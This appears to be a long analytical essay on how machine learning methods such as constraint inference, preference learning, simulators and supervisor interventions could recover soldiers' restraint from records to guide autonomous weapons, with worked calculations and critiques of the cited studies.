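A run of held shots is stronger evidence of a rule when crews would otherwise have fired often, but a strike log does not show how often they would have fired. Constraint inference can calculate that rate. An engineer specifies what the soldiers were trying to achieve, and software works out how often people with that aim would fire if nothing stopped them. The software then looks for the ban that best explains why the soldiers fired less.

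This is the strongest technical reply to the third step of the argument against learning restraint, which is that a learner cannot recover what its data omit unless someone adds assumptions. The reply starts from that premise and adds the assumptions openly, in a form that lets others check whether they fit soldiers.

### The quicker route nobody took

The basic idea, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), is that if a person could have done better and did not, something must have forbidden it.

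Suppose a patrol walks around the edge of a field to get from its base to a bridge. The walk takes 20 minutes, but walking straight across would take 12. If the patrol only wanted to reach the bridge quickly, every route shorter than 20 minutes must cross something the patrol had to avoid, such as a minefield.

Chou and colleagues turned this into a search problem. Their software divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a 0 if it is safe and a 1 if it is forbidden. Every cell the patrol walked on gets a 0. The software then generates quicker routes that the patrol could physically have taken, and requires each of them to contain at least one 1. A single quicker route usually doesn't show which of its cells is forbidden. But if it crosses only one cell that the patrol never walked on, that cell must be the forbidden one.

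People don't always find the best route, so the method allows some slack. If patrols may take up to 25 percent longer than the best permitted route, a 20-minute walk shows only that routes shorter than 16 minutes are off limits.

For a weapon, the quicker route corresponds to a shot that would have served the soldiers' purpose better than waiting. If they waited anyway, the method classifies the shot as forbidden.

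### Finding the likeliest ban

Usually many maps of the forbidden cells fit the same walks. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among these maps. They assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but don't always pick the best. In their model, the probability of a course of action ξ with reward R(ξ) is proportional to e^R(ξ), so each extra point of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

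A set of bans C removes some courses of action. The probability of any course that C still allows is then

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C),

where Z(C) adds up e^R over everything that C allows. A course that C forbids has probability zero. For N people acting independently, the probability of everything they did is the product of N such terms, which has Z(C)^N at the bottom. The top of the fraction depends only on what they did, so a ban can make their behavior more probable only by shrinking Z(C). The best single ban is therefore the one that removes the most tempting options nobody took.

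Suppose ten soldiers can each fire now (worth 3), wait (worth 2) or leave (worth 0), and all ten wait. With no ban, Z is e³ + e² + e⁰, or about 28.5, and the chance that one soldier waits is e²/28.5, or 26 percent. The other rows of the table work the same way.

| Ban | Z | Chance that one soldier waits | Probability that all ten wait, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 26% | 1 |
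| Leaving | 27.5 | 27% | 1.4 |
| Firing now | 8.4 | 88% | about 200,000 |
| Firing now and leaving | 7.4 | 100% | about 720,000 |

A ban on firing makes the soldiers' behavior about 200,000 times more likely than it would be without one. Someone who initially gave such a ban a one-in-a-thousand chance should end up more than 99 percent sure of it. A ban on both firing and leaving fits the behavior even better, but only because waiting is then the only option.

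Suppose firing was really worth −1 to these soldiers, perhaps because the shot would have given away their position. Without a ban, each would have waited 84 percent of the time, and a ban makes the ten waits only about 1.5 times likelier. The person who gave the ban one chance in a thousand should hardly change her mind. If firing was worth 3 but waiting was worth 4, because a clearer shot was coming, a ban makes the ten waits about 22 times likelier. The record is the same in all three cases, so the inference depends on the values the engineer assumed.

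The formula also makes an assumption about how consistently soldiers pursue those values. Halving all the original numbers describes soldiers who choose more erratically, and cuts the factor from 200,000 to about 2,700. Doubling them raises it to about 1.5 billion.

### The grid and the walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on a simulated traveler crossing a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The traveler preferred short routes and could move horizontally, vertically or diagonally, but some cells, kinds of ground and moves were off limits. The software knew the layout and the preference for short routes. It added one ban at a time, always choosing the one that ruled out routes with the highest total probability, and stopped when the next ban would improve the fit too little.

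From 100 journeys, the software identified a banned kind of ground, a banned move and several banned cells. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the traveler would almost never have done anyway because it leads away from the goal. With fewer than ten journeys and a very lenient stopping rule, the software could match the journeys closely while inferring many bans that did not exist.

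If soldiers never have a reason to fire at a hospital, their decisions provide no evidence of a rule against it, so the software would not learn one. The missing rule does no harm until a sniper on the hospital roof creates a reason to fire. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which software chooses the start and goal of the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. Commanders can't send patrols past a real hospital to see whether they fire at it, but they could test soldiers in a simulator with a sniper on the roof.

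In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and gave the software the people's paths, but not the obstacle's position. The software correctly inferred that something was in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but enough to make a walk through the others unlikely. It also wrongly marked three clear squares.

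In this test, the researchers first recorded people crossing the same space with no obstacle in it, and inferred the walkers' ordinary preference for short paths from those walks. An armed force could do something similar by recording the same crews before and after a change in the rules of engagement. If the enemy and the mission stayed the same, any shots the crews began passing up would reveal the change, though headquarters would already have the new rules in writing.

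Discretionary restraint, the kind no rule requires, has no baseline like the empty floor, because nobody can film the same soldiers acting without their scruples.

### What the soldiers wanted

Constraint inference therefore needs someone to supply the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behavior, so methods in this field usually assume that the rewards are observable. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) defends this assumption for robots, whose goal may simply be the shortest path or time.

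A soldier watching an armed man may want to kill him, follow him, save ammunition, stay hidden and get home. Ukraine's ePoints scheme is about as close as war comes to a published reward, but its point values leave out everything else a pilot cares about. If an analyst put those values into the formula, pilots who passed up a kill would look as though they were obeying a ban. A pilot who spared a soldier to avoid exposing the drone team's position would be counted as evidence of mercy.

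A natural response is to infer the goals and the bans together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, with simulated travelers on a small grid. Ten journeys came from a traveler who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The software received the 20 journeys shuffled and unlabeled. It sorted them into two types and estimated what each type liked. It marked cells as forbidden if neither type had entered them and banning them made the 20 journeys more likely overall.

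The method recovered both tastes and the ban on water. On a 5-by-5 grid, its average squared error in identifying the forbidden cells was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that require the reward to be specified in advance. It also wrongly marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither traveler had visited them. Separating the two types of traveler helped little in finding the bans, since a version that treated all travelers as one type identified 94 percent of the forbidden cells, compared with 96 percent for the full version.

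The idea has some promise for soldiers, who also pursue different aims. If crews hunting a commander, guarding a convoy and searching for rockets all leave ambulances alone, a shared ban explains this better than any one crew's mission. But the software cannot distinguish a ban from a dislike that everybody shares. All the crews may hate the thought of shooting a child, whether or not a rule forbids it. A dislike and a ban can lead to different decisions when the stakes rise, because a strong enough reason can outweigh a dislike, while the law's ban on deliberately targeting civilians applies however much there is to gain.

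People separate norms from desires partly by watching how others react. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019), 200 American adults read about a restaurant customer who leaves a tray on the table. They became less confident that returning trays was a norm, but their confidence rose again if another customer then asked the first to return it. A second story, about littering, produced the same pattern. In the littering story, a model that included both norms and personal desires matched people's judgments well, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a model with desires alone and 0.46 for one with norms alone. In the tray story, the model with desires alone did just as well as the combined model.

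Military files contain some reactions of this kind, such as reprimands and orders to abort. They could help a learner decide whether a crew was obeying a norm or following its own preference, without having to guess the crew's reward. However, Tan and Ong also found that participants expected a norm to change what people want. A soldier who has trained under the laws of war for ten years may no longer want to take the shots they forbid. In the worked example, his value for firing would be −1, and the method would find almost no evidence of the rule that produced that value.

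### What the soldiers could have done

Computing Z requires a list of everything the soldiers could have done and what would have followed from it. If the list is wrong, the software can mistake inability to act for restraint. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both. In their example, a speed limit that keeps a car below 100 kilometers an hour and a weak engine that makes it accelerate slowly both count as constraints.

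This may not matter much for a driver's assistant, since neither the law nor the engine will change during the trip, but it matters a great deal for a weapon. The method would treat crews as obeying a ban when their superior had not unlocked their missiles, so someone would have to use weapon status and clearance logs to identify which crews were free to fire before the software saw the data.

Newer methods have less need to know what would have followed from each action. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), the software learns from the demonstrations how its surroundings respond to its actions. It takes a short stretch of expert behavior, changes the actions slightly and simulates the result. If the altered version earns more reward than the expert did, counting an estimate of later rewards, the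 software treats it as something the expert was probably avoiding. The researchers prove that any such improvement must break a constraint if the expert's behavior was the best the constraints allowed and the simulation is exact, though they do not expect either condition to hold perfectly.

They combine these simulated temptations with a principle from optimization theory. If a person has made the best permitted choice but could still gain by moving further in some direction, a constraint must block that direction. Similarly, an observer can infer where a fence is from a hiker who walks along it toward a hut on the other side, but not from one wandering in the middle of a field.

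The method works well for simulated robots. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect, against 0.43 for the main rival method. In five harder simulations, robots trained with the learned constraints broke the true ones 35 to 97 percent less often than robots trained with the rival method. The constraint learner was given only examples of safe behavior, while the rival method was also given 200,000 recorded steps that might include violations.

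This approach suits combat less well than robotics. A slightly altered motor command resembles thousands of others in a robot's recorded data, but launching a missile is very different from watching through a camera. If the records contain only crews who held fire, the software has no data on what a launch does, and its simulation of one would be a guess. Zhang and colleagues list the need for accurate simulation of behavior outside the demonstrations as a limitation of their method, along with the need for a known reward.

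An air defense exercise such as the one TNO used would probably suit constraint inference better than most combat. The crews' purpose is relatively clear, the flight of a missile is well understood, and the log records the aircraft's movements. Even then, an analyst would need to know which battery was responsible for each target. Otherwise, when a crew left a target to a neighboring battery, the software would infer that firing was forbidden.

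### When one soldier fires

Suppose an eleventh soldier joins the ten who waited, and he fires. A ban on firing would give his shot a probability of zero, so a ban can no longer explain the soldiers' behavior. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. The methods of Peng and Billard and of Shah and colleagues have the same requirement. A single unlawful shooting in a thousand encounters could therefore prevent these methods from learning a prohibition that everyone else obeyed.

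Investigators could first remove known crimes from the data, but they would need to judge the shootings by some standard other than the soldiers' conduct. They would also miss crimes that nobody had reported.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replace absolute bans with penalties. They tested this on grids where one move in ten did not go as intended, so even a careful traveler could land somewhere it should not. With ten soldiers who wait and one who fires, the best-fitting penalty reduces the value of firing from 3 to about −0.2. The software can now learn some restraint despite the one soldier who fires, but a machine that matched these soldiers' choices would still fire one time in eleven.

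A penalty also makes a rule hard to distinguish from a preference. Chou and colleagues had rejected penalties for this reason, because an observer can't tell whether somebody was avoiding the penalty or just pursuing what he wanted.

A Bayesian approach treats each rule separately and allows for occasional violations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), simulated villagers pick apples under rules, some of which concern other people's land or cleaning a river. A newcomer starts with a list of possible rules and assumes that most villagers obey whichever ones exist. When villagers repeatedly pass up apples on a neighbor's land, the newcomer assigns a higher probability to a rule against taking them. One theft lowers that probability, but not to zero. This method needed far less experience than earlier methods that learn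 from punishments.

The newcomer also assumes that everyone else knows the rules for certain, which Oldenburg and Tan admit may be false. In a real unit, if an inexperienced private fired because he misunderstood an order to hold fire, the newcomer would treat the shot as evidence that there was no such order.

### How much unseen ground to forbid

In the worked example, a ban on both firing and leaving fitted best, because nobody had done either. Scobee and Sastry note that if the software may choose any set of bans, the best fit is always to forbid everything that does not appear in the demonstrations. A drone trained this way on 20 missions could fly only where those missions had gone.

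The researchers propose three ways to limit the choice of bans. Engineers can supply a list of plausible bans, penalize each additional ban, or add bans one at a time and stop early, as the researchers did on the grid. Each method adds information that the demonstrations don't contain.

A list of plausible bans differs from written rules because the software still has to learn from the soldiers' behavior which bans they follow. With 20 candidates, such as bans on firing near schools, at ambulances or at people with raised hands, there are about a million possible combinations. But the software can never learn a ban that no one thought to list, such as one on firing at a man who is carrying a wounded friend.

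Peng and Billard dispense with the list by adapting positive-unlabeled learning. Everything the demonstrators did carries the label "allowed", and everything else starts without a label. The software then repeats a cycle:

1. It trains a simulated robot to earn as much as possible while respecting the bans found so far.
2. It keeps the runs that earn more than the demonstrators did, since those probably broke a rule somewhere.
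3. Within those runs, it marks the situations most unlike anything in the demonstrations as forbidden.
4. It trains a classifier to separate these from the demonstrated situations, and starts again.

The third step depends on a distance threshold that the engineer chooses. A threshold of zero forbids almost everything unvisited, while a high one forbids very little. Peng and Billard admit that choosing it can be tricky. For a simulated robot with 18 measurements of position and movement, they set it by assuming that about 80 percent of the situations in the unconstrained robot's runs were reliably forbidden.

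In a test with a simulated robot arm and ten demonstrations, the software identified 94 percent of the forbidden space, and the arm entered forbidden space on fewer than 1 percent of its steps. But only 48 percent of the space the software marked as forbidden was actually off limits. Restricting an arm this much for safety is reasonable when it is reaching around cylinders, but a weapon restricted this much would often fail to protect its own side.

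Distance is also much easier to define for a robot arm than for a battlefield. Two positions of the arm can be 3 centimeters apart, but it isn't obvious whether a man with a rifle is more similar to a man with a hoe or to a woman with a rifle.

The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | The goal | What actions lead to | Violations in the data | What limits the bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
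| Chou and colleagues | Needs it in advance | Needs it in advance | None | Grid of cells |
| Scobee and Sastry | Needs it in advance | Needs it in advance | None | List of candidates and a stopping rule |
| Glazier and colleagues | Needs it in advance | Needs it in advance | Allows some | List of features |
| Oldenburg and Tan | Needs it in advance | Needs it in advance | Allows some | List of possible rules |
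| Peng and Billard | Needs it in advance | Finds out by trial | None | Distance threshold |
| Shah and colleagues | Learns it | Needs it in advance | None | Unvisited cells and a stopping rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | Needs it in the main version | Learns it | None | Simulated changes to expert behavior |

Both methods that allow for violations must be given the goal, and the one that learns the goal assumes there are no violations. Combat records would require a method that learns the goal and allows for violations, because soldiers' goals are uncertain and some soldiers break the rules. The ambiguity would then be harder to resolve, since the method could attribute any shot not taken to a goal, a ban or a lapse.

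### From a foot soldier to a drone

Learning constraints is attractive partly because a machine might reuse them elsewhere. Peng and Billard's software learned to keep a robot away from four cups, and the same robot then avoided the cups when given new start and end points. Transferring a constraint to a robot with a different body is harder.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver in a forest whose rule is not to hit a tree. She also never enters the area just in front of a tree where, at her speed, she could no longer brake or turn away. An observer therefore cannot tell from her safe trips whether the rule is about the tree or that area. The paper proves that, under idealized conditions, constraint inference recovers the larger region, meaning every situation from which failure has become unavoidable.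 That region depends on the vehicle as well as on the rule.

They confirmed this with two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. After roughly 200 demonstrations with each car, the software inferred a noticeably larger forbidden region for the less agile one.

A foot soldier's restraint also depends on what his body can do. He may refuse to cross an open square below a row of windows because he could not get out in time if someone fired at him. A drone that learned from him to avoid the square would be too cautious, since it could leave in a second or two. This matches the finding that a constraint learned from a less agile body makes a more agile one overcautious.

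A drone can be less agile than a soldier in one respect, because its missile takes longer to reach the target. A rifle bullet arrives almost at once, and the soldier can stop after one round. A missile may be in the air for many seconds, long enough for a child to come out of the house, so harm becomes unavoidable earlier. A constraint learned from one body transfers well to another if the first was agile enough to avoid almost any failure, because the second can plan ahead and work out its own safety margin. If the first body already needed a margin, the second adds another and becomes overcautious. But a drone that did not plan ahead, and only checked the rifleman's rule at the moment of launch, would fire when it should not.

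Soldiers' physical vulnerability also affects the shots they take, and the theorem does not cover those. At checkpoints in Iraq, soldiers fired at cars that failed to stop partly because a bomb in the car could have killed them. A drone with nobody aboard and no troops nearby could wait without risking soldiers' lives. If it learned from those shootings what is acceptable, its standard would reflect the soldiers' fear as well as their judgment.

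Qadri and colleagues suggest gathering demonstrations from several different bodies and forbidding only what all of them avoided. For a weapon, that might mean combining demonstrations from foot patrols, helicopter crews and drone crews. But if helicopter crews had once fired on ambulances, ambulances would drop out of the shared prohibition, even if the other groups had always held fire on them. Another suggestion is to learn from features that do not depend on the body, such as "a child is within the blast area", instead of positions and speeds. That seems more promising for weapons, though someone must choose the features and the machine must be able to recognize them.

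### Rules with a memory

Many military rules depend on what happened earlier. A soldier may have to hold fire until a man shows hostile intent, and hold fire again once the man surrenders. Two scenes can look identical, with an armed man behind a wall, but require different actions because in one of them he shot at the patrol a minute ago.

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested a nonmilitary version of this problem. A simulated robot looks after a sick person and must give care only if the person's latest signal was consent. At each step, the person has a 10 percent chance of giving consent and a 10 percent chance of withdrawing it. Otherwise, the person gives no signal and the robot has to remember the last one.

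The researchers generated 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each and gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program. The program's input included the current signal and whether the robot had just given care, but not the person's last signal. In all 500 trials, the trained robot chose wrongly on between 30 and 70 percent of steps, sometimes giving care without consent and sometimes withholding it when the person wanted it. No reward based only on the current situation can capture the rule, because when the person is silent, the same situation sometimes calls for care and sometimes does not.

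Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would work if the robot's input included the missing fact that the last signal was consent. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but answer that designers will not know in advance which past events matter. Knowing that, they argue, is virtually the same as knowing the norm, and then there would be no need to learn it. Recording the entire past avoids the choice, but no two histories are the same, so the learner would never see the same situation twice.

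Their answer is too strong for military use. Engineers could record a dozen events, such as a shot, a warning, a raised hand and a clearance to fire, without knowing which ones soldiers respond to. Newer models can also handle long sequences without treating each one as wholly new, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to judge whole courses of action at once. But more memory creates another problem, because programs trained to copy people's behavior often just repeat their own past actions when they can see them.

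Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, which looks for a written formula that explains the behavior. The formulas use temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In it, the rule about hostile intent becomes

(¬fire U hostile) ∨ G ¬fire.

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "at all times from now on". In this logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. The second half of the formula therefore covers the case where the man never shows hostile intent, so the soldier must never fire at him.

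The software tries many formulas and favors short ones that the demonstrators mostly obeyed and that someone acting at random would often have broken. It therefore tolerates some violations and does not need to know what the demonstrators wanted. A lawyer could also read the chosen formula and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network.

Random behavior is a strange baseline for soldiers, however. A soldier who fired at random would shoot at trees, empty roads and his own side. Compared with him, every real soldier seems to follow a strict rule against shooting trees, although none had a reason to shoot one. The method avoids assuming a reward by ignoring whether the soldiers had any reason to fire, but holding fire shows restraint only when a soldier had such a reason.

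The comparison between the two approaches is also incomplete. Kasenberg and colleagues showed that inverse reinforcement learning fails the care-robot test, but they did not show that norm inference passes it. They say norm inference could find the consent rule in principle, though it would take a long time because the formula is complicated. A full set of rules of engagement would be far longer than that one rule.

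## Collecting the missing judgments on purpose

Constraint inference tries to get more out of the records that armed forces already keep. Another approach is to collect any decisions to hold fire that those records leave out. Researchers could ask soldiers what they would do in a given scene, put them in simulators or have them supervise a machine, and commanders could order crews to log the shots they pass up. Most of these methods also show how many opportunities to fire there were, which a strike log doesn't. The main doubt is whether people behave the same way when they know that nobody will die or that somebody will read the report.

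### Comparing options in scenes where nobody fired

Suppose an unarmed surveillance drone films a man with a rifle, and the crew keeps filming until he leaves. The crew could not have fired, so their not firing wasn't restraint. A researcher can still show the footage to 100 experienced operators of armed drones, ask them to imagine having a missile, and have them choose between options two at a time. Preference learning can therefore use scenes in which the crew had no opportunity to fire.

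The usual formula for turning such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Only the gap between two options' scores matters. The estimated gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of judges who chose one option to the number who chose the other.

If 90 of the 100 operators would rather keep watching than fire, watching scores 2.20 points higher than firing (ln(90/10)). If 70 would rather keep watching than leave, watching scores 0.85 points higher than leaving. Leaving must then score 1.35 points higher than firing, so the model predicts that 79 of the 100 would rather leave than fire. The researcher can check this before anyone builds a weapon by asking the operators to choose between leaving and firing. If only 55 would rather leave, a single scale of scores does not describe these operators.

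The model has to score features such as a child or a raised rifle so that it can handle new scenes. In this invented example, the operators choose only between firing and holding.

| Scene | Would fire | Score for firing minus score for holding |
|---|---|---|
| Armed man alone | 80 of 100 | 1.39 |
| Armed man with a child beside him | 5 of 100 | −2.94 |
| Armed man alone, aiming at a patrol | 98 of 100 | 3.89 |
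| Armed man aiming at a patrol, with a child beside him | Predicted: 39 of 100 | −0.44 |

The child lowers the score by 4.33 points in the second scene. The prediction in the last row assumes that she lowers it by the same amount when the man is about to shoot someone, which may be wrong. A fire log would be blank for all four scenes, but here the researcher can ask about the last one too.

The formula gives an infinite gap when answers are unanimous. If all 100 operators would hold fire, the gap is ln(100/0). By the rule of three, as many as 3 percent of such operators might still fire, so we can conclude only that holding leads by at least 3.5 points. Engineers usually keep scores finite by penalizing large ones, which turns an absolute prohibition into a strong preference against firing.

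A split vote is ambiguous too. If 70 operators prefer watching and 30 prefer leaving, they may all be wavering, or there may be two groups who are each quite sure. Asking the same people again on another day would help tell these two cases apart.

### Questions about invented scenes

Archive footage contains only what happened in front of a camera. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) used software that also learns from invented events. The software first learns from recordings how its surroundings look and how they respond to actions. Then it makes up sequences of events, asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels.

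The software looks for four kinds of sequence: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those the model scores highest, those it scores lowest, and those least like anything the person has labeled. The high-scoring ones are especially useful for a weapon, because if the model gives a top score to a strike on a wedding, a soldier can correct it before the machine has fired at anything.

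In one test, a program had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner farthest from the trap and almost never went to the trap. Rival methods could ask only about places the program had visited, and they did not learn to recognize any unsafe positions. The program then failed 75 percent of the time when it started near the trap. When the training included questions about invented situations, the program recognized every unsafe position and never entered the trap.

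In these tests, programs that knew the true reward answered in place of people. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with paid contractors. The task was to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the software could learn to generate video of it. One contractor at a time then watched generated clips, for ten hours in total, and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment was. The trained program collected two of the three apples on average. The whole process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial and error, and most of the falls that did happen were by the contractors.

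The researchers also removed every recording in which a contractor fell and retrained the system, which was then about as safe as before. It had learned to avoid an edge that nobody in its recordings had crossed. A weapon would have to do something very similar, learning to avoid shots that nobody in its recordings had fired.

But the researchers had already decided what was unsafe and instructed the contractors to draw a negative curve near the cliff's edge. Soldiers would have to make that judgment themselves, about scenes that are much harder to read.

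Invented scenes can also be too strange to judge. Reddy and colleagues let the software make scenes less realistic in exchange for more information, but in a car-racing game it did best when every scene had to be physically possible. If a rifle turns into a hoe halfway through a generated clip, a soldier may still give an answer, but it would be hard to tell what the soldier was judging.

### In the Moment

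DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried a version of this with medics. It announced a program, In the Moment, for decisions on which trusted experts disagree (DARPA, 2022). The program's manager, Matt Turek, explained that the usual ways of evaluating AI don't work for such decisions because they require people to agree on the right outcome.

The program began with triage, in which a medic with too many casualties decides whom to treat first. Researchers ask each participant hard questions and use the answers to score the person on a few attributes. One, merit focus, is how much weight a medic gives to a patient's responsibility for what happened. Another, affiliation focus, is how far the medic favors patients from the same unit. An AI system then tries to decide as that person would. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version in which a language model rates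 how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to the person's scores.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and an unadjusted model treats him first. When the same model is told to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first.

Early tests of whether people trust a machine more when it decides as they do were discouraging. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics that found no significant link between similarity and trust. The next study found a link for one attribute, the priority a person gives to saving the most lives, but not for the other, which concerned patients' later quality of life. The researchers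 found a link for both after they changed their scoring method and reanalyzed the same data, so that result needs to be tested on a new sample.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, used such a sample of 64 military medical staff. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was about 0.22, so closeness accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unadjusted one, they picked the matched AI 85 percent of the time. British researchers ran similar trials at two bases in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a government news story from March 2026, describes the design but gives no results.

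The program's most useful idea for restraint is to model one person at a time. A machine modeled on one crew would at least be consistent, unlike one trained on many crews who disagree, and a commander could choose which crew it should resemble. Cohn and colleagues say their methods should also apply to rules of engagement.

Nobody in the program seems to have tried that, and there are reasons to be wary. The program measures whether people will hand decisions to a machine that resembles them, so a machine that fires too readily would score very well with a soldier who does the same.

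The profiles also need a lot of answers. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate one takes 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in the trial of 32 and six per scenario in the study after it. Researchers also have to name an attribute before they can score anyone on it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) defines *low protocol focus* as a willingness to break a rule that was not meant for the situation. This is close to what the patrol showed when it spared the girl with the goats, but a score for willingness to make exceptions does not identify which exceptions to make.

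The main objection to all these questions is that a soldier at a desk may choose differently from the same soldier under threat. McVay and colleagues put participants in a freer virtual-reality exercise with sudden threats, and report that their earlier answers predicted what they did there, including how they responded to the threats. They do not report how strongly the answers predicted behavior, and the participants were in no real danger.

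The objection is stronger against predicting what soldiers will do than against teaching a machine. There is no reason to make an uncrewed drone copy what a frightened soldier does in half a second, and the answer he gives after thinking may be a better standard. But a machine taught from those answers would be learning soldiers' opinions rather than their conduct.

Comparisons will probably miss the restraint that soldiers show without deliberating, as when a walker stops at a snake, because the soldiers may not know what stops them. Comparisons also miss whatever is not in the clip, such as the sound of a child or what a soldier has learned about the village over a month.

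### Simulators

In a simulator, the soldier has to decide whether to fire. Police forces have long used shoot/don't-shoot tests, in which a suspect appears and the officer has seconds to make that decision. The designer sets the number of opportunities to fire in advance, so it's possible to calculate how often someone held fire. The designer also knows what the suspect was holding, and so can tell whether holding fire was right, which is seldom clear in real encounters.

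A designer can also change one detail of a scene at a time. Suppose 100 soldiers each face 20 scenes in which an armed man stands outside a house and the rules allow them to shoot. A family is at the window in half the scenes, chosen at random. If the soldiers fire in 600 of the 1,000 scenes without a family and in 50 of the 1,000 with one, the family's presence explains the difference. A strike log of the same scenes would list the 650 shots and omit the 1,350 times the soldiers held fire.

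Most existing tests would not produce this data because they measure recognition. The suspect pulls out a gun or a phone, and the officer has to tell which. An officer who sees that it is a phone no longer has a reason to shoot, so not firing does not count as restraint under the definition used here. To record restraint, a test would need scenes in which firing is lawful and useful but some soldiers still hold fire.

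Results also depend on how realistic the test is. In much of the early work, people pressed a button marked "shoot" or "don't shoot" when shown photographs. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, argued that this reveals little about what officers do in the field, and used much more realistic simulators. According to *Lois James* (Crime and Justice Research Alliance), officers in those simulators were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones.

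A later test of 659 Milwaukee officers pointed the other way. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical review of that study, reports that officers were more likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects by mistake, but only in ambiguous encounters where the suspect was not hostile. The two studies differ in their officers and their scenes, so both may be right. Machines trained on different studies could still learn opposite lessons, so whoever chooses the scenes affects what a machine learns about whom to spare.

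The obvious weakness of a simulator is its low stakes. A soldier knows that waiting will not get him killed, so he may wait longer than he would on patrol. He also knows that firing will not kill a child, so he may fire sooner. These errors are in opposite directions and probably vary from scene to scene, so no single correction would remove them.

Simulators also fail to capture restraint exercised over a long period. People who enter a shooting simulator expect to have to decide whether to shoot, probably within a minute. The drone crew watched for twenty minutes on an ordinary shift, with no signal that it was time to decide.

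### When a supervisor says nothing

Another method lets the machine act while an experienced supervisor watches and takes over when it goes wrong. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also treat it as information when the supervisor does not take over. As long as she leaves the machine alone, its behavior counts as good enough. If she takes over, the moments just before count as bad, and what she does next counts as an example to copy.

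For a weapon, this would have to happen in a simulator or with a launch button that does nothing. The machine watches a man with a rifle, and the supervisor can cancel a shot or order one. If the machine holds fire for twenty minutes and the supervisor doesn't intervene, the record contains twenty minutes of holding fire that an experienced person accepted, which is a kind of evidence no strike log contains.

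Spencer and colleagues tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. They marked as bad the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three meters of driving.

| Method | Moments of human control | All recorded moments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | 1,680 | 1,680 | Still collided |
| Learning only from takeovers | 223 | 560 | No collisions, but jerky steering |
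| Learning from takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | No collisions, smoother steering |

The second method produced jerky steering because most of its examples were emergency swerves. A weapon trained only on a supervisor's vetoes would likewise have many examples of averted disasters but none of uneventful watches.

Silence is good evidence of approval only if the supervisor would otherwise have spoken up. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put this into a formula. The probability that she steps in is

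Φ(gain − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gain is how much better she thinks her own action would be than what she expects the machine to do, and c is the effort of stepping in.

Suppose that canceling a bad shot gains 2 points and canceling a good one gains nothing. If stepping in takes no effort, she stays silent for 2.3 percent of bad shots and 50 percent of good ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that a shot was good by 22. If the effort of stepping in subtracts 3 points, perhaps because she has to justify each veto to a colonel, she stays silent for 84 percent of bad shots and almost 100 percent of good ones. Her silence then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence that the shot was good. A learner that ignored this effort would take her silence as approval of nearly everything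 the machine did.

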